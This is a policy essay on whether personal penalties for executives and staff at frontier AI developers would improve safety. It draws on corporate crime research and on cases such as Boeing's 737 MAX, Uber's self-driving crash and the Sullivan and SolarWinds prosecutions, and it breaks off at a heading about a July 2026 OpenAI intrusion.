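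In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the leaders of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices barely reacted to the certifications, which suggests that investors learned little from them. But Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that shares in bank holding companies rose when their executives certified. Banks' accounts are particularly hard for outsiders to judge, so certification may tell investors more about them. A frontier developer's safety claims are even harder to judge. However, both studies measured what investors believed, which is only indirect evidence of whether executives became more honest.

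Clawbacks seem to produce the same kind of substitution. Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in 2015 that companies which voluntarily adopted clawbacks for false accounts relied less on optimistic accounting and more on changes to the business.

Nevada did the opposite in 2001, sharply limiting the personal liability of officers and directors. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, so the law may have attracted companies already inclined to be careless, rather than changed how executives behave. That would still be a concern for AI policy, since a state that shields executives could attract developers who intend to rely on that protection.

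In most of these accounting studies, executives responded to personal exposure, but often by shifting their risk-taking to areas the law did not cover. A frontier developer could easily do the same. If a chief executive faced prison for releasing an untested model to the public but no penalty for running it inside the company, the company might use it internally for longer and give it more access. The public release would then look safer, but the total danger might not change.

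### Threats to the manager and threats to the firm

Natural experiments seldom allow a direct comparison between punishing people and punishing companies, because a law usually changes the penalties for both at once. The criminologist Sally Simpson and her colleagues have tried to address this problem by giving managers and business students short stories about a manager tempted to break the law. The researchers vary the details at random and ask readers how likely they would be to break the law in that situation.

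In a 1996 experiment, Paternoster and Simpson had people read stories about price-fixing, bribery, false sales figures and illegal pollution, and asked them what the manager and the company each stood to gain or lose. Readers who strongly disapproved of an offence gave little weight to these gains and losses. Among readers with weaker moral objections, the threat of legal punishment or of losing other people's respect made the offence less tempting.

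A 2007 study of American managers by N. Craig Smith, Simpson and Chun-Yao Huang found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on whether managers said they would offend. It worked indirectly, by influencing how wrong they thought the act was and what other consequences they expected to face. This gives little support to the idea that a legal threat aimed at the manager is decisive by itself. A law might still do some good by convincing managers that skipping a safety test is shameful.

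Survey answers about a hypothetical company are weak evidence of how people would act at a real one, because respondents don't risk losing a large bonus by choosing the honest answer. The scenarios are better for comparing motives than for predicting how often people would offend.

Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and two colleagues statistically combined the available studies of corporate crime in a 2016 meta-analysis. They grouped the studies by whether the authorities had used new laws, punishment, non-punitive measures such as inspections and advice, or several of these together. Only the combinations reliably reduced offending by both individuals and companies, while punishment alone had no consistent effect. They thought that regular inspections with some education or cooperation could also do much to reduce offending.

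The combined studies used different definitions and methods, and many concerned pollution or tax, where inspectors visit often. Still, the result fits the Korean figures fairly well. It also counts against a simple version of either position, since fining the company more and threatening its chief executive with prison are both forms of punishment, and neither provides for inspections.

### From factories and banks to a frontier developer

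Korean workers die in accidents every week, so a chief executive there can see what the risks are and who has gone to prison over the deaths. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, and an executive who has seen no one punished for one can easily assume the penalty isn't real. This is one more reason to penalize skipped precautions, which would happen often enough for executives to see others punished.

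Because accidents are rare, it is also hard to tell whether a law is working. In the earlier example, running a test reduced the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5% per release. The chance of 100 releases without an accident would be about 13% if every developer skipped the test and about 61% if they all ran it. A long clean record would therefore be only modest evidence that the law had made anyone safer. Researchers would learn more by counting skipped tests, postponed launches and near misses.

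The New England bankers are a better match for AI executives than the factory owners are. They took small risks every day that became disastrous only in a depression, and researchers could see the difference in their lending before the losses occurred. But those bankers could lose much of their families' wealth, while many founders of AI companies are too rich for most fines to matter. No study discussed here measures how billionaires respond to the threat of prison or of losing control of their company.

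Their convictions may matter more than their money. Some leaders of frontier developers believe that the world will be safer if their company builds powerful AI before a less careful rival does. Paternoster and Simpson found that strong moral objections to an offence made its costs and benefits almost irrelevant. Conversely, an executive who thinks a quick release is a moral duty might accept a personal risk that would stop someone who only wanted a bonus. This is speculation, but it suggests that personal penalties would work best on ambitious managers below the founder, who usually have less wealth and are less certain about their mission.

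Competition could also weaken deterrence. The banking evidence is mildly reassuring, because New England's more exposed bankers were more cautious even though some of their rivals had less to lose. But a cautious bank could wait for a depression to show that its caution was justified. An AI developer that delays a release by three months may lose customers and staff during the delay, and its chief executive may worry more about those losses than about a court case several years away.

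If a state exposed AI executives to personal penalties, researchers would struggle to find a comparison group. There are only a few frontier developers, and nearly all do business in California. Researchers might be able to compare companies just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but there may be only one or two of each. They could instead compare the same companies before and after a new law, but those companies' models and safety tests change every few months. Regulators could make such a study possible by collecting consistent records of which tests each developer ran, and when, well before any new penalty takes effect.

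## Whether the penalty reaches the person who decided

The New England bankers lent more carefully when a failed bank could cost them their savings. Modern American executives rarely face that threat, because the company or an insurer usually pays. When prosecutors do charge someone, they often choose a person who had little say in the decision.

### How executives avoid paying

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware lets a company indemnify its officers, which means paying their legal costs, settlements, judgments and fines. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that their conduct did not harm the company's interests. For a criminal fine, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was illegal. An executive convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine without knowing of the violation might well meet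 these conditions.

In the earlier example, a $133 million penalty was enough to deter a chief executive from skipping a safety test. If the company pays the penalty instead, its expected loss at a 30% chance of detection is only $40 million, while skipping the test saves it $300 million.

Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can cover even liabilities that Delaware law bars the company from paying. Policies exclude deliberate fraud, but usually only after a final court ruling, so a defendant who settles stays covered. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets, and found 13. Insurers could in theory make up for this by demanding better safety practices, but Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people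 in the industry for a 2010 book, found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered.

Since 1986, Delaware has let companies use their charters to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and in 2022 it extended this to senior officers. This protection, called exculpation, does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law, and officers remain liable if the company itself sues them. It applies only to claims by the company and its shareholders, so if a model shut down a hospital's network, the hospital could still sue an executive who had personally taken part in the wrong.

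Nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence or industry ban, but others can pay an executive's fine unless the law forbids it. American law forbids companies to pay their officers' fines for bribing foreign officials, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay or insure against the fines it imposes on their staff. An AI law could copy either rule.

A company might respond by raising the chief executive's salary. That would weaken the deterrent less than it seems, because the executive would receive the raise whether or not they skipped the test, and would still lose money if caught. Legislators should probably still let companies pay executives' legal fees. In 2008, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former KPMG staff because prosecutors had pressed the accounting firm to stop paying their lawyers.

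### The duty to watch for danger

Directors can owe damages to their own company for failing to oversee it, under a duty named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. They breach it if they make no real attempt to create a system for reporting problems, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Either way they must have acted in bad faith, as Pierluigi Matera explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), and courts look harder at risks critical to the business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had killed three people. The board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Safety testing is presumably just as central to a frontier developer.

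The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held that officers must make a good faith effort to learn about problems in their own areas and must deal with them or report them upward. An officer who has credible evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it falls outside their role.

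At a frontier developer, this oversight duty would oblige a head of safety to report an alarming test result up the hierarchy. But carelessness is not enough for liability. Officers breach the duty only if they act in bad faith, and even "gross negligence" in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. The McDonald's suit ended weeks later without anyone paying damages. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the shareholders' claims against the directors failed too. Shareholders can normally sue on a company's behalf only if its board is unfit to decide whether to sue.

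Petrin argues that lawsuits by outsiders can make these vague duties more specific. Once a court has held a company liable for a certain kind of harm, its directors have seen a red flag and would struggle to defend ignoring similar harms. By this logic, a judgment against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting would oblige its directors to review how ChatGPT handles threats. The argument works better for recurring harms than for the first disaster of its kind, and Petrin accepts that managers are harder to hold liable for harms they could not easily have foreseen.

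### Boeing and the pilot who told regulators about training

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight control software, MCAS, which a single faulty sensor could activate by mistake. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case for three years. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) blamed two technical pilots for misleading the officials who decided how much training 737 MAX pilots needed. It said senior management had not facilitated the deception, and the department gave this as one of its reasons for not requiring an independent monitor.

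Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, counting anything Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. By Becker's reasoning, a fine equal to the gain is too small unless the company is certain to be caught.

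Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee. Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, worked on simulators and advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on training and manuals. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* accuses him of hiding from the FAA an important change to the plane's MCAS software. In November 2016, after MCAS seemed to activate at low speed in a simulator, he messaged a colleague, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)."

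At Forkner's trial, a senior engineer testified that he had told Forkner by phone that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The defence replied that there was no record of the call, and that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that left out the change. A test pilot testified that Forkner had merely seen a fault in the simulator. In March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner. According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, the trial never explored the effect of managers' orders to minimise pilot training, or how Boeing had missed the flaws in MCAS.

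The charge largely determined whom prosecutors could blame. A charge of deceiving a regulator implicates whoever spoke to the regulator, while one about the design would have implicated the engineers and managers who approved a system that relied on one sensor. California's SB 53 penalizes false statements but not dangerous releases. If legislators extended those penalties to individuals without changing the list of violations, the staff who write a risk report could be easier to punish than the executive who releases the model.

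People above Forkner paid little. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle charges that he misled investors after the crashes, according to the SEC (2022). He had left the company with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. The directors settled a Caremark claim brought by shareholders for $237.5 million. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) reports that insurers paid all of it, and that the money went to Boeing, which had by then lost more than $20 billion over the crashes.

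The case against the company also ended without a conviction. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute after all. Boeing promised $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as FlightGlobal reported. Victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that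 the court had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

### Uber and the safety driver

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, should have been watching the road but was streaming a television show on her phone.

Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, and had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one. Five days before the crash, a manager had warned Uber executives by email that the cars were often in accidents and that some drivers did not seem properly trained.

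The investigators gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

Vasquez was clearly at fault, but so was the company that gave one person the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. A frontier developer's internal use of AI could easily create similar jobs. An employee who supervises dozens of AI agents overnight might approve one harmful action among thousands, and would be much easier to blame than the executive who decided one supervisor was enough.

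### Who gets charged when companies settle

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied 306 agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which US federal prosecutors deferred or dropped a case against a company. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases. They charged 414 people, most of them middle managers rather than senior officers.

Garrett's figures suggest that an executive whose company settles has little reason to expect charges. They do not prove that prosecutors let guilty executives go, because some companies may have broken the law without any one person committing a crime that prosecutors could prove.

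Executives may even be able to use shareholders' money to avoid personal penalties. In 2009 the SEC accused Bank of America of misleading its shareholders about bonuses at Merrill Lynch, which it was buying. The bank agreed to pay $33 million, but Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the settlement, partly because the managers accused of deceiving the shareholders were using those shareholders' money to end the case. He reluctantly accepted a revised settlement of $150 million in 2010.

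Meta's shareholders made a similar accusation about the $5 billion that the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay in 2019 over privacy violations. They alleged that directors had overpaid so the regulator would not pursue Mark Zuckerberg personally. Their $8 billion suit went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company director to do so, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The defendants settled on the second day, so the court never ruled on the accusation.

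Since 2015 the Justice Department has tried to address this by making companies identify the individuals involved if they want credit for cooperating. That helps only if the company identifies the right people. Its executives often have influence over the internal investigation, and they have an obvious reason to prefer that a technical pilot is blamed instead of them. An outside investigator who reports to independent directors would be better, though a founder's company may have few such directors.

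### Should engineers answer too?

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, wants courts to judge the people who design, test and maintain AI systems instead of focusing on the technology. He thinks laws about computing power or product defects let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause.

Choi suggests that the "customary care" test for doctors and lawyers may suit AI better than the usual reasonable-care test, because AI methods change quickly and experts disagree about them. Under this test, a professional is liable only for departing from established practice in the field, and following a respectable minority practice is a defence. Experts would have to explain in court what AI developers normally do, which would tell the public more about safety testing. Courts could also condemn obviously bad practices without waiting for experts to agree on the best ones.

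Judging negligence by customary care lets the industry set its own standard, so an engineer who tested too little would not be negligent if every frontier developer did the same. Negligence also requires an actual injury, so a skipped test that hurt nobody would go unpunished.

In one of the two arrangements Choi describes, engineers remain ordinary employees, so their employers share liability for their negligence and have good reason to insure and defend them. California law also generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Engineers at a San Francisco company would therefore rarely pay damages themselves, and making them liable for negligence would add little to corporate liability.

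If the law instead treated engineers as professionals, they would each need malpractice insurance, which does not yet exist for AI. They might also need a licence, though Choi is not convinced it is essential. Professional status could help an engineer stand up to a chief executive, because the risk of losing a licence is a better reason than doubts alone for refusing to sign off on a bad test. Unless engineers had real power to refuse, though, professional liability would mainly give companies more people to blame. According to a review on Jotwell, even Choi's article *AI Malpractice* treats professional liability as a longer-term answer and concludes that strict liability is preferable in the near term.

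### Which rules keep the blame at the top

| Approach | Who is most likely to take the blame | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate liability | The company, and perhaps an employee it identifies | Shareholders |
| Ordinary prosecution | Whoever left the clearest evidence | The individual, if convicted |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Someone with the power to prevent the violation | The officer if the sentence is prison, possibly the company if it is a fine |
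| Senior manager regime | The manager named in advance | The manager, if the rules forbid reimbursement |
| Officer certification | The officer who signed | The officer, if the statement was knowingly false |
| Professional negligence | The engineer who did the work | The employer or an insurer |

The responsible corporate officer doctrine protects best against scapegoating, because people who lacked the power to prevent the violation have a defence. It would have given Forkner and Vasquez some protection and put their bosses at more risk. But prosecutors still choose which powerful person to charge, and they rarely charge anyone.

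A senior manager regime makes it harder for a company to pick a scapegoat after an accident, but easier to pick one beforehand by assigning the most dangerous responsibility to somebody expendable. The only individual fined over TSB's failed migration was its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. Certification has a similar problem, because chief executives who must certify their companies' accounts often ask subordinates to sign certificates first, which gives the executives someone to blame later.

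Making the final decision to deploy one of the chief executive's listed responsibilities would prevent much of this, as long as the law did not allow it to be delegated. A head of safety would still be accountable for the quality of the tests. The law should also forbid the company or an insurer from paying either person's fine.

### Founders and public benefit corporations

At some developers, the person who makes the decision also controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta but only about 13% of the shares. A $1 billion fine on Meta would therefore cost him roughly $130 million, which is close to the personal penalty in the earlier example. Corporate fines affect a founder like him much more than a hired manager, although $130 million is a small part of his wealth. Sam Altman did not receive shares when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, so a fine on OpenAI at that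 point would have cost him little through ownership.

A founder's control also weakens discipline inside the company. Meta's directors depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats, so they are unlikely to claw back his pay or sue him. Altman had no such votes, but he was still hard to remove. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

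Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who delay a profitable release for safety, but does much less to punish those who don't. People harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce it, and shareholders can generally sue only if they hold at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares if it is listed. Unless the charter says otherwise, directors who strike the wrong balance without a conflict of interest have not acted in bad faith, so the company can still excuse or indemnify them.

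To win the Delaware attorney general's consent to its reorganisation, OpenAI agreed that its directors must consider only the company's mission, and not its shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. A director could no longer defend a reckless release by citing a duty to investors, but the arrangement does not appear to set any personal penalty for breaking this rule.

An industry ban may be the most effective penalty for a founder who is too rich to fear fines, since it takes away control of the company. The ban would have to cover the founder's voting rights as well as the job. Otherwise Zuckerberg, for example, could resign as chief executive and still choose the board that appoints his successor.

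## Whether fear of personal blame hides warnings

Mark Forkner's message saying he had "basically lied to the regulators" helped prosecutors charge him. Anyone at Boeing who followed the case could have concluded that it was safer not to write such things down. People who distrust personal blame worry mainly about this effect. A frontier developer relies on its staff to record bad news, such as a test that understates what a model can do or an AI agent that behaved oddly. If a prosecutor could later use such a note to prove what its author knew, a sensible employee might mention the problem by phone or not at all. The people who could fix it might never hear about it, so punishing individuals could cause the accidents it is supposed to prevent.

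Arlen made a similar argument about companies that avoid investigating themselves, but here an individual employee decides not to look for problems or not to write them down.

### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

The usual alternative is a just culture, an idea that the British psychologist James Reason popularised in a 1997 book on industrial accidents. He wanted organisations to encourage people to share safety information, and even reward them for it, while making clear which behaviour was unacceptable and could still be punished. One of his tests is whether someone with similar training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing that person will probably prevent very little.

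Hospitals use a version of this idea. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* recommends redesigning the system after a human error, coaching staff who take risky shortcuts, and considering discipline for those who consciously disregard a substantial risk. The response depends on what the person did, not how badly the patient was hurt. Staff who conceal a mistake lose their protection from discipline, because the organisation offers it in return for honesty.

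Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. Prosecutors and juries judge a decision already knowing its outcome. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* notes that the severity of an outcome skews judgment, and that different professions may disagree about what is acceptable. Suppose a head of safety supports a release that carries a 2% risk of disaster. The decision will look reasonable afterwards in 49 cases out of 50 and may look reckless in the other, although the head of safety knew the same things each time.

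### The hospital units that reported more errors

The best-known evidence for a just culture comes from Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. In the early 1990s she joined a team measuring medication errors in hospitals. She surveyed staff about their units while trained investigators separately measured the errors. She expected well-led units to make fewer errors.

Edmondson instead found that, across eight units, investigators detected more errors where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst. Edmondson then sent a second researcher to interview staff and watch them work, without revealing her findings or hypotheses. In the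 two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that mistakes were natural and that it was normal to document them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a more punitive unit who said a mistake had left her feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on people's willingness to report errors as well as on how many they make. This is persuasive, but eight units is a small sample, and nobody had a complete count of the errors, so some of the better-led units may actually have made more. The nurses also seem to have feared an angry manager more than a prosecutor. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, a later study of 78 nursing units by Vogus and Sutcliffe, found that careful working habits were associated with fewer reported errors, particularly where nurses trusted their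 managers. A low count can therefore mean that a unit is safe or that its staff are afraid to report. A regulator who ranked frontier developers by how many incidents they reported could punish the most honest one.

### Reporting in aviation

Evidence from aviation suggests that the threat of legal penalties can discourage people from reporting mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead.

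NASA removes the names from reports sent to its Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA cannot use a report to penalize the person who wrote it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can also avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they sent NASA a report within ten days, unless the FAA has found them in violation within the previous five years. The system has received about two million reports.

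That total does not show how many pilots would have reported without protection. Denmark's experience is more useful because the law changed suddenly. In 2001 its parliament made reports from pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. It also made failing to report an offence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control service, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to 40 to 50.

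Such a large jump is hard to explain without the change in the law, but it does not show how much came from the protection and how much from the new duty to report. The increase in reported near misses is probably the better measure of what Denmark gained, since many of the other reports were presumably about minor problems.

The European Union adopted a similar approach in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Aviation staff must report listed incidents within 72 hours. Governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learn of only through a report, and employers may not punish the person who made it. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation also leaves national criminal law in place, so a pilot in a country that defines criminal negligence broadly still has some reason to hesitate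 before reporting.

### The security chief who hid a breach

Chief information security officers do the job most like that of a frontier developer's head of safety. They look for flaws in their own company's systems, report them to executives who may not want to hear about them, and rarely have the final say. American authorities have brought well-known cases against two of them.

Joe Sullivan became Uber's security chief in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier data breach, and he testified to the FTC about the company's security. In late 2016 hackers broke in again in much the same way and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement, which Sullivan helped draft, that described the theft as security research.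 He then approved statements telling the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. He also told Uber's next chief executive, falsely, that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating* gives his sentence as three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). Because Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach and Sullivan had caused the company to stay silent, the appeals court did not need to decide whether he had that duty himself. A head of safety who hid an incident from a federal agency already investigating the developer could face the same charge.

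Sullivan was convicted for concealing the breach, not for letting the hackers in. If he had told the FTC promptly, Uber would have been embarrassed, but he probably would not have been charged. The case gives security chiefs a good reason to report breaches. It also supports the complaint about scapegoats, because prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, even though Sullivan had told him about the agreement with the hackers.

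### The SolarWinds case and candid memos

Security chiefs had better reason to worry about the case against Timothy Brown, who ran security at SolarWinds, a Texas software company. In 2020 the company learned that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its software updates. The SEC sued the company and Brown in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about its security. This was the first time the SEC had charged a security chief over his work in that role, according to Debevoise's *Resisting Hindsight Bias* (2023).

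The SEC drew much of its evidence from Brown's presentations to his bosses, messages between colleagues and the company's assessments of its own weaknesses. Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations (2024), a group of more than fifty people and organisations, objected in a court brief that security staff would keep tentative findings to themselves and avoid routine assessments, and that companies would publish too much about weaknesses hackers could exploit. "Cybersecurity professionals should not have to consult lawyers before sending an email", they wrote. The group had an interest in the outcome, and said only that the case had "probably" already discouraged discussion at some companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that twenty former security and law enforcement officials also asked the court to consider whether the case would make companies reluctant to come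 forward.

In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let it pursue one about a statement on SolarWinds' website, which described better security than the company's internal documents did. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes that decision as an exercise of its discretion, so the case left it largely unclear what security chiefs can safely write.

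The claim about the website illustrates the problem. When a company's public statements are more favorable than its private records, it can fix the weakness, correct the statement or stop keeping the records. The law is meant to encourage the first two, but it is often easiest to stop keeping the records.

### How security chiefs say they have responded

Surveys suggest that security staff have noticed these cases, but provide little evidence about what people now avoid writing down. In July 2024 a research firm surveyed 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies on behalf of BlackFog, which sells security software. BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability* reports that 70% thought less of the security chief's job because of stories about personal liability. About a third saw a "no-win" situation, in which security chiefs face trouble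 inside the company if they report failings and prosecution if they don't. But 49% thought the possibility of prosecution would improve accountability and transparency, and only 15% thought it would deter people from taking the job.

Fastly, which sells internet and security services, surveyed 1,800 IT leaders and found that 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the previous year because of worries about security chiefs' liability (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fastly finds 93% of organizations work to reduce CISO liability risk*, 2025). Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, notes that 41% were involving security chiefs more in board-level decisions, 38% were increasing legal support for security staff, and 38% were checking their security disclosures more closely.

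Both surveys come from companies that profit when executives worry about security. They record only what respondents said, and nobody compared the number or frankness of internal reports before and after the cases. It is good if security chiefs now speak to the board more often, but closer checking of disclosures could make them either more accurate or just vaguer. The surveys give some support to each side, and neither shows that blame has made security worse.

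### What a frontier developer could lose

Fear of blame would probably weaken evaluation reports first. At OpenAI, the advisory committee depends on a Capabilities Report that other staff write. A writer who feared blame could truthfully state that a model had not crossed a threshold, but leave out that the team had only two days to test it. Even internal reports like the one METR read at Anthropic might end up as bland as the public versions if their writers feared prosecution.

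Written dissent is also risky for the person who writes it. An engineer who objects to a launch, is overruled, and keeps working on it has created evidence that they knew of the danger and carried on. Staff might send their objections through the company's lawyers, hoping that legal privilege would keep them confidential. That would slow warnings down and make them harder for a regulator to obtain.

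It is also reasonable to worry that developers would struggle to fill the safety post, though the evidence for this is thin. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them could earn a great deal in a research job with no personal liability. The head of safety would carry the legal risk of a release without having the final say. But only 15% of BlackFog's respondents expected liability to put people off becoming security chiefs, and Sheedy found no link between feeling accountable and excessive stress among Australian bankers.

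### Punishing silence instead of mistakes

Supporters of personal liability can reply that the law should punish people for hiding a problem and treat them more gently if they report it. Fear of punishment would then be a reason to write problems down. Denmark's law worked this way, and in effect, Sullivan's prosecution did too.

The more a regulator reduces fines for people who report their own mistakes, the smaller the fine for concealment needs to be to make reporting cheaper than silence. Suppose a head of safety discovers that a test they approved was badly designed, and the fine for the mistake is $100,000. If a regulator has a 30% chance of finding out anyway, silence has an expected cost of $30,000, while reporting costs the full $100,000. An additional fine for concealment would have to exceed about $233,000 to make reporting cheaper. If the regulator halved the original fine for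 people who reported themselves, a concealment fine of about $67,000 would be enough. If it waived the original fine, reporting would be cheaper even without a concealment fine.

The calculation leaves out damage to the person's career, which a regulator cannot waive. It also applies only to someone who already knows about the mistake, so a law against concealment still needs a separate duty to test and keep records.

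### Drafting a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet certain conditions. One for frontier developers might read:

> A regulator may not fine or ban a person for an unintentional mistake in testing or supervising a model if that person reports it within ten days of discovering it and before learning of any investigation. No one may use the report as evidence against the person who made it. These protections do not cover anyone who deliberately skipped a required test, falsified a result or had already concealed the problem.

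The ten-day limit comes from American aviation. Without the exclusion for deliberate violations, a chief executive could skip a test, collect $40 million for releasing on time and report the violation a week later. The protection should cover only the individual. The developer would still have to fix the problem and could owe a penalty, although reducing the penalty might encourage it to support employees who report.

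A law can protect an incident report without protecting the facts in it. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps companies' required incident reports out of evidence in court, but investigators can still use records that exist independently of the reports. If the protection covered those records too, a developer could keep its most damaging documents from prosecutors by including them in a report. California's SB 53 does not appear to offer a comparable safe harbour to employees involved in the incidents that developers must report.

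NASA's role suggests that reports should go to an agency without the power to punish. Keeping the people who file them anonymous would be much harder than in aviation, because a report about an unreleased model would probably identify the developer, and perhaps the few people who ran the test. The law would therefore have to forbid retaliation even when everybody could guess who wrote the report.

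Warnings before a release need their own rule, because the people who give them may not have made a mistake. The law could bar prosecutors from using a written warning against the person who gave it, but let them use it against an executive who received it and went ahead. That would make dissent safer for engineers and riskier for a chief executive to ignore. Some staff would then object to every launch, and the advisory committee could miss a serious warning among dozens of routine ones. Requiring each warning to cite a specific test result or missing safeguard would help.

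### Which penalties discourage candour

The objection is strongest against penalizing the people who run tests and write reports for ordinary carelessness. Choi's proposal to judge engineers' negligence would do this, and the engineers' own notes would often be the best evidence against them. The objection also applies to the head of safety under a senior manager regime. Records of what they checked can help a manager meet the reasonable-steps test, but a record of doubts they failed to pursue could lead to a fine.

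The argument that fear of personal blame hides warnings is weaker against the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which does not hold engineers liable if they had no power to stop a release, and can hold executives liable regardless of what they knew. A written warning can still count against an executive, though, as it did against John Park.

The objection barely applies to penalties for lying to a regulator, retaliating against an employee or knowingly signing a false certificate, because people can avoid all of these by being honest. It is also a weak objection to punishing a chief executive who skips a required test, because an inspector can prove this from the missing result without using anyone's candid memo. A chief executive could still tell staff not to put their doubts about a test in writing, so the law should require the test report to include any disagreement among the people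 who ran it, and make it an offence to order them to leave it out.

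## The July 2026 OpenAI intrusion judged under each regime

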